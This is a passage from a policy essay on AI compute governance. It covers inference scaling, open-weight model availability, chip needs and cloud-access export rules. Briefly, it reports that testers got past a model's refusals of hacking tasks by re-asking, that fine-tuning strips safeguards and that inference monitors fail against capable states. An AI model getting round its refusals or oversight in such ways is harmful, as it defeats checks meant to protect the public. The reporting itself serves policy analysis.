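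Developers can also plan for inference scaling when they train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that if users will attempt each problem many times, developers with a fixed amount of training compute do best to train a smaller model on more data than the standard recipe recommends. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so users can make more attempts. A developer under a training limit could therefore get more from the same legal run by designing the model for repeated attempts.

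### Models below the line

Caparelli Piochi's 2026 ICML paper, *The Inference Gap*, introduced the term "threshold decoupling" for pairing a model below a legal threshold with enough inference to match the frontier. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a third of the European threshold for high-impact models, yet R1 matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1.

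DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that a capable model can fall below a training compute threshold, but weaker evidence that extra inference made this possible. OpenAI's o1 also uses extra inference to reason at length, so without knowing its training compute, nobody can tell how much training R1's inference replaced, if any. More efficient training could explain the result just as well. R1 would also have been illegal under the MIRI draft, which sets a lower limit partly to allow for better methods.

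Caparelli Piochi adds that agents make the problem worse, since one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and together these can use far more computing than training the model did. That is true of a popular agent's total use, but not of a single task. For example, 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each to a model with 40 billion active parameters would use 4 × 10^18 operations, or four millionths of a 10^24-operation training run. A rule that applied only to jobs as large as training runs would not cover such a task.

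### Turning inference into better models

A developer can also use extra inference to improve the model itself. The method has two steps, amplification and distillation, which the developer repeats. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is the clearest demonstration, and Ord describes how it worked:

1. The starting model looked at a position and estimated which moves were best and who was likely to win. On its own it played by something like intuition.
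2. For amplification, a search program consulted the model thousands of times about possible continuations before each move. This played much better than the model alone, but used far more computing.
3. The amplified program played 25,000 games against itself.
4. For distillation, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the winners of the games. The improved model then made better choices without any search.
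5. The search program started again with the improved model and played better still.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had defeated a world champion. Its performance levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, played in about 1,160 rounds. By then, the model played at the level of a human professional without any search.

A language-model version would start with a model that reasons at length, or makes many attempts, to solve problems it can't solve quickly. The developer would keep the good answers and train the model to produce them with less reasoning. The new model could then solve harder problems by reasoning at length, and the developer would repeat the process.

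Most of the computing in such a loop could be inference. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters makes 100 attempts at each problem, and the developer keeps one billion tokens of the best work. Generating the attempts takes 8 × 10^21 operations, while training on the selected work takes 2.4 × 10^20, or 3% of the total. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would need about a month to generate the data and half a day to train on it. The fleet of 46,000 H100s that serves heavy users in the ten-million-worker example could generate the same data in about 15 minutes.

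Whether a training limit would apply to this depends on how regulators count computing. If they counted only the updates to the parameters and treated each round as a separate run, no round would come near the 10^22 operations at which the MIRI draft requires approval. If they added the rounds together and included the inference, the total would pass that threshold in the second round. The European Commission already counts rejected attempts when a developer generates private training data. Scher and colleagues include "iterative self-play" in their definition of a training run, which would cover AlphaGo Zero's method. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that collects good answers from an ordinary service and trains on them later.

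The evidence that developers run this loop with language models is indirect. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to help train o3, but wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had been seen to make the full loop work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla looked for two conditions that would make the loop affordable and found both. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size the standard recipe recommends, and the cost of running one set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year. The second estimate ranges from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on the averaging method.

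Cheap inference would help a developer run the loop, but companies also need it to serve customers at a profit, so these trends would probably have appeared anyway. Epoch AI describes developers training small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, which is distillation without the loop's repeated improvement. This gives cheaper models existing abilities but does not necessarily create new abilities. The loop could also stall, as AlphaGo Zero's eventually did, or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answers.

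### A few hard questions or a whole economy

The amount of computing needed for inference scaling at deployment depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose an ordinary answer from a model with 40 billion active parameters takes 1,000 tokens. An answer using 10,000 times as much inference would take 10 million tokens, or 8 × 10^17 operations, which one H100 could perform in about an hour at 20% utilisation. Sixteen H100s could produce about 340 such answers a day, but providing one a day to each of ten million workers would take about 460,000 H100s.

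This difference weakens the case for restricting only training. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon, Ord's example, may need only a few very good answers. If extra inference can supply them, a model below the training limit is dangerous when run by anyone with a small cluster, and no plausible limit on a country's chips would prevent that use. Governments would then face pressure to control inference too, including at banks and hospitals.

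Banks and hospitals would suffer most from a limit on chip numbers, because they need many good answers. Ord notes that OpenAI charges ten times as much for its most inference-heavy model, so quality already depends on what a customer can pay. In a country short of chips, most users would have to accept quick answers while a few well-funded organisations got better ones. The government could reserve computing for the work it considered most important, including military work.

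Under a universal cap, services would need more computing to reach a given quality. In an example from Epoch AI, a tenfold increase in training computing is assumed to make up for a tenfold cut in inference computing. A company that uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference could then provide the same quality with 10 units for each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20. A cap that held training at 1 unit would therefore make the service use about five times as much computing. Existing models above the cap would remain available, so the extra computing would be needed mainly for improvements that companies would otherwise have trained into new models. Chips freed from research could meet some of the extra demand.

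Selective denial would put users in the excluded state at a disadvantage to their competitors. If their models had a tenth of the training compute of those used abroad, and the science test were a fair guide to office work, they would need between 4.5 and 10 times as much computing at the time of use to match foreign results. Other governments would be restricting the supply of that computing, so sparing these users would require an even higher limit on chips. Inference scaling also strengthens the argument, made in the dispute over H20 sales, that inference chips are strategically important apart from their use in training.

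The burden on ordinary users may shrink with time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to answer 27% correctly, and another needed about 5 million for the same score that December. But much of this saving comes from newly trained models and better software, so research restrictions like those in the MIRI draft would slow it. An excluded state might also get the savings late.

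### Proposals to control inference

Governments could keep a limit on training and lower it to account for inference. Ord suggests a rule that covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also covers models above a smaller figure, such as 10^24, if post-training has taught them to use large amounts of inference. This rule would catch more capable models but would be less simple. The smaller figure might also have to be very low. The rule of thumb implies that training would have to be limited to about 1.6 × 10^21 operations to keep a model given 10,000 times the inference from performing as if it had been trained with more than 10^24. One H100 could reach that limit in about six weeks. A ban at that level would affect much of the training that universities and ordinary companies do, so keeping the limit narrow depends heavily on whether the gains from extra inference plateau.

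Another approach is to test models as people will use them. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest amount of reasoning a customer can request, test for dangerous abilities at that level, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk applications. According to Ord, the European code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference into account. Testing would hardly affect ordinary users unless a model failed, but keeping records would raise the same privacy problem as storing prompts for inspectors. The declarations also work only if the provider controls how customers run the model, and the publisher of an open-weight model does not.

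Cloud companies, which rent out much of the computing, could also look for unusually large inference jobs and extend identity checks and record-keeping from training customers to inference customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that inference is harder to track than training, where a few identifiable customers commit to long jobs. Inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them from automated programs. Tracking might reveal thousands of agents working on AI research, but it would probably miss a single dangerous question that one H100 could answer in an hour. For comparison, Meta's employees used enough tokens in a month for six million such answers.

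Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that major providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. These methods work reasonably well when the company running the model cooperates and its users are not especially skilled. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards built into it. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

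Controlling inference is an awkward fallback for selective denial. An excluded state need not cooperate, so restricting its supply of chips is again almost the only option. The controls that do work would apply mostly to customers of commercial services, many of whom are the ordinary users the policy was meant to spare.

### Acting before dangerous models exist

Barnett's case for letting people run existing models depends on none of them being catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues similarly write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Once such systems have been trained, governments would have to control both inference and training, and the controls on inference would be more invasive. Scher and colleagues apply the same condition to models that can do much of the work of AI research, since better algorithms could make up for restrictions on hardware.

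They also expect such controls to be harder to enforce. To check that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, inspectors need to know what people are asking it to do, which makes this harder than checking that nobody is training a new model. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that verification would become more difficult and expensive as models improved, and might become impossible.

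Their judgement is already less certain. Coding agents have since become a regular part of research at OpenAI, although heavy use does not prove that they greatly speed it up. A universal cap adopted today would leave those agents running, unless its members decided that the agents had crossed the line and restricted inference too. A cap adopted later, when models are more capable, would be less likely to leave ordinary use alone.

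Selective denial can't meet the condition for long, because the denying states go on training more capable models. Once one of those models is dangerous to run, they must also keep the excluded state from getting the model and the computing to run it.

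## Running open-weight models on domestic hardware

For now, an excluded state can easily get strong models because several developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Supporters of selective denial can therefore argue that a state barred from frontier training loses little, since it can run a good open-weight model on chips inside its borders and keep most of the ordinary benefits of AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some advantages of this. Users can host the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it for years, because the developer can't change or withdraw it.

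The argument holds only if someone publishes a good enough model, the licence allows the use, the state owns enough suitable chips, and its engineers can run the model on them. In late 2026 the supply of models is good and the licences are tolerable. Chips are the main difficulty, at least for a country that wants to use agents heavily.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures, for each major open-weight release, how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No open model had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown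 to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its own capabilities index between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September closed models held the top four places on another Artificial Analysis index and open models the next four.

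These figures leave out unreleased models. That is reasonable for estimating what a bank loses, because its foreign competitors can't buy those models either.

The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a whole program, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for its closed competition, and on a set of very hard questions answered without tools, it scored 39.4 against 65.8. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to its *Open-weight models*.

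Open models also lag behind closed ones on long tasks. Mozilla finds that both can handle work that would take a person less than eight hours. Closed models can also handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and open models reach that level about 4.4 months later.

Test scores may somewhat overstate the ability of open models, since a developer can train for the kind of task that public tests contain. Agent Arena instead ranks models by the outcomes of real users' sessions. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but only 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

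Open models' lag behind the frontier matters little for a ministry's pension chatbot or for processing a bank's loan applications, because the work has a fixed standard and an open model that meets it today will keep meeting it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation for much the same reason. The lag matters more in long, complicated agent work, which is also where use has been growing fastest.

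### What the licences allow

Downloading the model is easier than running it. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, is about 1.56 terabytes and takes three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

The licence for K3 lets most users modify the model and use it commercially. However, a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in 12 months, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. This clause would probably not affect a hospital that runs K3 for its own staff, but it would affect a national cloud company that serves thousands of businesses. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot has sought up to 30% of the revenue those three companies would earn from K3 services. TMTPost's *免费的代价*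 describes open licences more generally as becoming a way for Chinese developers to charge.

A fee is an ordinary business cost that an excluded state could accept. Sanctions that stopped Moonshot from signing an agreement at all would be worse, but Moonshot could not delete existing copies, and the state's own courts might decline to enforce the licence. The state could also fall back on older models such as Kimi K2.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI lists as open without restrictions on use.

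### One server or thousands

A parameter stored at 4 bits takes half a byte, so a trillion parameters take 500 gigabytes. Real files are somewhat larger because developers keep parts of the model at higher precision. The 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, is 594 gigabytes, according to the software firm Lushbinary. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits, but with only 46 gigabytes left for keeping track of users' conversations. GMI Cloud, which rents out such servers, calls eight H100s the minimum and prefers eight H200s, which have about 1,130 gigabytes.

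Weaker chips such as the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, can also run a trillion-parameter model. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, lists eight H20s as sufficient for an earlier Kimi model of about that size.

Kimi K3 needs much more hardware because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), it needs either a server of eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's newest chips and barely hold it, or at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. An excluded state is more likely to own H100s, which vLLM's guide did not recommend for K3, but the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in four servers for $64 an hour.

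One copy of a model is enough for a company or a ministry, but not for a country. The table uses the earlier example of ten million workers, with H100s at 20% utilisation. Light use means 10,000 tokens per worker a day, and heavy use means a million.

| Model | Size of file | Least hardware | H100s for light use | H100s for heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 GB | A good laptop | 42 | 4,200 |
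| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | One H100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 594 GB | Eight H100s | 370 | 37,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | Eight B300s or 32 H100s | 1,200 | 120,000 |

Light use of K2.6 would take 47 eight-chip servers, which is a modest purchase for a government. Heavy use would take about 4,700.

The main obstacle is finding someone willing to sell the country 120,000 chips, which could also finish a frontier training run within weeks. Cost is a smaller obstacle. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, light use of K3 would cost about $2 per worker a year and heavy use about $210, which most employers would pay if the agents were useful.

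A country with a fixed number of chips has to choose between better answers and more answers. Suppose the denying states allowed it 3,200 H100s, the number that could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. Each worker could then have about 86,000 tokens a day from K2.6, but only about 26,000 from K3, the strongest open model.

Ord pointed out in the Forethought essay that a developer who publishes a model has already paid for its training, while whoever runs it pays for the inference. If new abilities come mostly from extra inference, such as longer reasoning, a free download is worth less to its users. Ord adds that it also becomes less dangerous, since a thief or a terrorist would need the computing power to run it.

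### What fits on a laptop

No plausible restriction could stop people from running the smallest models. gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion active parameters, which take up about 1.8 gigabytes at 4 bits. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory could generate up to 55 tokens a second. At that speed, a light user's daily allowance would take about three minutes, but a million tokens would take five hours, which rules out heavy use of agents. Some useful models are even smaller. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal.

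These models are weaker but still capable. gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single H100, scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, 152 for Kimi K2.6 and 158 for GPT-5.5. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a gaming chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. On that evidence, a country restricted to consumer hardware would be perhaps a year behind, compared with three to six months for a country with plenty of data-centre chips.

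Even this fallback works only if consumer chips stay on sale, and the MIRI draft's controls on sales to non-members could eventually extend to laptops.

### Huawei's chips

A state that can't buy American chips could try to buy Chinese ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three quarters of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but more memory (128 gigabytes). Eight of them have enough memory to hold Kimi K2.6, and sixteen have enough for K3. Serving ten million heavy users of K2.6 would take about 49,000 of these chips, if Huawei's software used them as efficiently as Nvidia's software uses Nvidia chips. That is about 2.5% of the two million AI chips that the Council on Foreign Relations, using deliberately generous assumptions, projected for Huawei in 2026.

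China would probably want most of these chips for itself. It has more than 700 million workers. If all of them used agents heavily, that would take about 3.5 million chips, not counting training. Light use would take only about 35,000. How many chips China could export therefore depends a good deal on how fast agents spread at home and how badly its own laboratories want the chips.

Buyers would also take a legal risk. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A bank that needs access to dollars would have to care about that risk, though a government already cut off from them may not.

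Software for Huawei's chips is also less convenient. vLLM announced support for K3 on Nvidia and AMD chips the day Moonshot published the model, but its list of supported hardware did not include Huawei's. A country with Ascend chips might have to wait for Huawei to adapt a new model, or do the work itself.

### Finding the engineers

K3 can be started with a single command on supported hardware, but running it well takes more skill. vLLM's developers raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 chips by adding a small model that drafts several tokens at a time for the large one to check. According to Wallstreetcn, the American cloud company DigitalOcean had to choose its hardware, tune the software and check its results against Moonshot's own before offering K3.

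Still, more than ten companies managed to offer the model, several of them small. One competent team can run a service for a whole country, and much of what it needs to know is public. The work is harder on older hardware, because the newest models come with instructions for the newest chips. An excluded state would need better engineers than a rich customer does to get the same service, but probably not many of them.

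### A few publishers, mostly in China

A handful of companies supply the good open models, and the strongest of them, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese. These companies can stop releasing their models' parameters. Alibaba, long a major publisher of open models, kept its largest model closed in 2025 and launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its parameters.

If all the Chinese publishers stopped releasing open models, other countries would still have American ones. By Raschka's figures, the best open model in December would then have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three. That extra delay is tolerable, but Amazon had published its model only two days earlier, and an American company is an awkward supplier for a country that the US government has decided to exclude.

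Users could not easily rebuild the models themselves. Mozilla reviewed 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Moonshot has commercial reasons to keep publishing its models. In July 2026 it stopped taking new users because it was short of computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). If other companies host the model on their own chips, Moonshot can earn a share of the revenue without owning the hardware. Chip shortages may therefore help keep Chinese models open. If so, a better supply of chips could make publishing less attractive. This is a guess about motives, though, and Moonshot might publish anyway to win customers abroad.

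A more awkward problem for supporters of selective denial is that China, the main target of American controls, is also the source of the best models that other excluded states could download. If the controls stopped frontier training in China, new open models would appear more slowly for everyone. Users in China and elsewhere would still have the existing models, but the promise that they can always download something nearly as good as the frontier holds only while the controls fail to stop frontier training in China.

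### What a universal cap would change

Under a cap, anyone who had downloaded a model could keep using it, subject to the rules on hardware. Kimi K2.6 would fit within the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit that the MIRI draft sets for an unmonitored cluster, but K3 would not.

Replacing the models would be harder. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations each. The draft's limit is 10^24, so nobody could legally repeat any of those runs. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach the limit after training on 1.6 trillion tokens, half the number used to train the European Commission's small example model, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

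If better methods cut the training compute needed by two-thirds each year, developers could train a model as capable as R1 within the limit after about 15 months, but the draft restricts the research that produces such gains.

The draft would also restrict upgrades to existing models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training. The draft would forbid training an older model for more than 10^23 further operations, or about 160 billion tokens for K3, and the attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning would use up part of that allowance.

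Closed models would also stop improving through large training runs, so the lag between open and closed models would become a fixed difference in quality. If the cap had taken effect on the day of Raschka's comparison, that difference would be between a score of 337 for the best open model and 368 for the best closed one.

### Whether a lag is enough

Open-weight models let ordinary users keep using AI, but they also make it harder to deny AI to selected groups, because a military or a criminal group can download the same file as a hospital. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on short hacking tasks and found it about as good as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months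 through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

Safeguards don't help much once the parameters are public. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Moonshot went further and removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training. The model still scored 81.0% on the company's own exploit-writing test, compared with 90.5% for a version from before the removal, so it kept most of the ability.

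Supporters can reply that they only want to delay the excluded state's access to an ability. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. On this view, selective denial succeeds if the excluded state stays half a year behind while its ordinary users get nearly everything they need.

This is a fairly good reply where defenders can act within six months. Software companies can often fix a flaw in that time, but their customers may take much longer to install the fix. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a critic's objection that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delaying AI help with pathogen design by six months may achieve very little. A delay helps with MIRI's main worry, a model that escapes human control, only if someone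 solves the problem in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and they regard that as far too short.

The lag also depends on how the excluded state gets its models. A state that downloads open models stays a few months behind the frontier without doing any frontier training. Banning its large training runs therefore adds little delay unless it would otherwise have been ahead of the open models, which most countries would not have been. A ban on China's training runs would also affect the supply of open models, because Chinese laboratories produce the best ones.

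Governments could try to end this access by forbidding developers to publish model weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. A joint American and Chinese rule could work much better, at least for new models. Excluded states would then keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to ask foreign companies for access to anything newer.

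## Using foreign clouds and AI services instead of domestic chips

A state without enough chips of its own can use chips in other countries over a network. Supporters of selective denial can cite this as a way around their hardest problem, which is that enough chips to serve a country can also train a large model. If the chips stay abroad, their owners can see roughly what customers do with them and stop forbidden uses, while banks and hospitals in the excluded state keep using AI. But the owners and their governments can also cut off the banks and hospitals.

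### Three services

The simplest form of remote access is calling a hosted model. The customer needs no chips, no copy of the model and hardly any engineers. This is also the only way to use the best closed models. But the host receives every prompt and can change the model, withdraw it or close the customer's account.

A customer can instead rent chips and run a model of its choice on them, usually an open-weight one. It then doesn't need its own hardware or building, but it still needs engineers to load the model and keep it running well. The customer also keeps its own copy of the parameters, so if one provider drops it, it can move the model to another that has free chips. Transferring Kimi K2.6's 594 gigabytes takes about 80 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

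Customers who rent chips to train a model can keep the model after the rental ends. A hospital group that rents 16 H100s for a week to fine-tune a model can use the new version for years, on any hardware that can run it. A company that rented enough chips for a frontier run could do the same, so a training-only restriction has to cover rented chips as well as owned ones.

| | Calling a hosted model | Renting chips to run a model | Renting chips to train |
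|---|---|---|---|
| Control of data | The host receives every prompt | Data goes abroad, but the customer runs the software | The training data goes abroad |
| Speed of response | Slight delay | Slight delay | Hardly matters |
| Foreign currency | Continuing bill | Continuing bill | One bill per run |
| Legal jurisdiction | The host's, and that of the country where the servers stand | The provider's, and that of the country where the chips stand | The same, until the run ends |
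| Local skills needed | Few | Engineers | Engineers and researchers |
| Left after a cut-off | Nothing | The model | The last copy of the model brought home |

Distance is a minor problem. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50 milliseconds to each exchange. Nobody would notice that in a chatbot that takes seconds to answer. The delay may be too long for controlling a robot arm or approving a card payment, but small models on local hardware can do those jobs. The traffic is also small. At four bytes per token, ten million workers each using a million tokens a day would exchange about 40 terabytes daily, or less than four gigabits a second on average.

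Money is a bigger problem for a poor country. Renting the 46,000 H100s those workers need would cost about $800 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, or $80 per worker. Buying them at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost $1.4 billion once, plus electricity and buildings. The country would pay in foreign currency either way, but it would owe rent every year, and sanctions on its banks could stop the payments even if the provider were willing to continue.

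Some organisations cannot send their data abroad. A hospital may be breaking the law if patient records leave the country, and American authorities can demand data from an American provider wherever it is stored. Even companies that are free to choose their supplier hesitate. Haslam (2026) writes in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that some big users now insist that the host keep none of their data, or use servers with no outside connection. A foreign cloud can agree to keep no data, but it cannot offer servers with no outside connection.

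### The case for controlling cloud access

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, makes the best-known case that controls on cloud access are more precise than controls on chips. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can keep checking who its customer is, see how much computing the customer uses, and reduce or stop the service at any time. It already measures usage for billing, so it does not have to read anyone's data.

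Heim and Egan proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of any customer whose use passed a high threshold, initially 10^26 operations for a training run, and refuse that much computing to particular organisations of concern. Below the threshold, providers would report total use by region every six months and flag customers who came close to it, in case they were splitting a large job among several providers. They advised against barring whole countries, at least until models proved dangerous enough, because a blanket ban would push China to build its own chips and send other customers to less regulated hosts.

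*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) adds that providers can usually tell what type of job a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference, from non-confidential information that they mostly already have. They need to make this distinction because a provider that looked only at volume would mistake the largest inference customers for frontier laboratories. A national service with ten million heavy users of a model with 40 billion active parameters would use 8 × 10^23 operations a day, passing 10^26 in about four months without training anything.

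In September 2025, Microsoft disabled certain services for an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance. The company first reviewed its own business records, including the defence ministry's use of storage and AI services, and it left the ministry's other services running. A chip seller could not have reviewed a customer's use this way or cut off only part of it.

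But a provider sees only its own machines, which is a serious gap. Heim and Egan themselves warn that a country might send many small jobs abroad to free its domestic chips for training. Suppose an excluded state has 46,000 H100s, all busy serving those ten million workers. If foreign clouds take over that work, each provider sees only harmless inference, and the state can use its own chips to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Controls on cloud access can therefore target frontier training precisely in a country with few chips. In China, generous access for ordinary users would also help the laboratories that the controls are meant to restrict.

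### The American rule of November 2026

Until recently, American law restricted rented computing much less than chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

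The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, largely closed this route. It created two new licence requirements. The first applies to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran and Sudan, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The second applies to shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

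Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the first requirement, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide such customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP, counted at one site or across linked sites. Sites are linked if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The requirement also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers.

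The rule does not distinguish training from inference. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to hinder companies in these countries from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the aim the same way. But further on, the bureau writes of preventing access to computing at a level usable for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold is based on computing capacity, so a company that rents 1,000 H100s needs a licence whether it uses them to train models or to answer customers' questions.

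The bureau did exempt one use, commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". These systems are among the largest ordinary uses of AI, so the exemption shows that a government can spare a use because of its purpose, whatever its scale. The bureau could say much the same of fraud filters and hospital image reading, but it left those to case-by-case licensing. Anyone relying on the exemption presumably has to satisfy the supplier that the chips do nothing else, and the same check would work for a fraud filter.

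### What the threshold leaves room for

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about four racks of GB200s. For training, the table assumes 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. For inference, it assumes a model with 40 billion active parameters, with H100s at 20% utilisation. The GB200 column uses Epoch AI's more detailed model of inference.

| | 760 H100s | Four racks of GB200s |
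|---|---|---|
| Time to train to 10^24 | 38 days | 38 days |
| Time to train to 10^25 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time to train to 10^26 | 10 years | 10 years |
| Light users served | 16 million | Up to 100 million |
| Heavy users served | 160,000 | 400,000 to 1 million |

The threshold is very strict for a limit on frontier training. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 42 times as many chips as the threshold allows. The bureau could have set it ten times higher and still kept any one customer from finishing such a run on H100s in less than a year. That customer could then have served 160 million light users without a licence. The bureau may have chosen the low figure because developers can spread training over several sites, or because it also wanted to limit inference, as its wording suggests. The threshold would still allow a run of 10^24 operations, the size at which the MIRI draft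 would ban all training, in less than six weeks.

760 H100s can serve many ordinary users in a small country, but only about 2% of China's more than 700 million workers, even at light use. A company that only calls a hosted model would have to use about 160 billion tokens a day to occupy that many chips, which is far more than any hospital would use, though a large internet company could easily reach it.

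The definition of linked sites may somewhat favour inference over training. A company could in principle rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres and serve about 150 million light users by running a separate service at each site for a different group of customers. It could not easily train one model across those sites. But the company would have to give up moving work between sites when one gets busy, because balancing work is part of the definition of linked sites.

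It also matters whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all such customers of a data centre together. The bureau refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating these customers from the rest. If the customers count together, a Chinese-owned clinic that rents eight chips could push a data centre over the threshold because a Chinese developer already rents 755 there. The operator might well turn the clinic away to avoid this.

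The second licence requirement affects countries that are not under an arms embargo. A Malaysian telecoms company now needs a licence to get advanced American chips for its own data centre, while American companies in Malaysia do not, provided that the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. In practice, this pushes five countries towards renting chips from American companies instead of owning them. Their ordinary users may get good service, but Washington will be able to interrupt it more easily.

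### How quickly access can change

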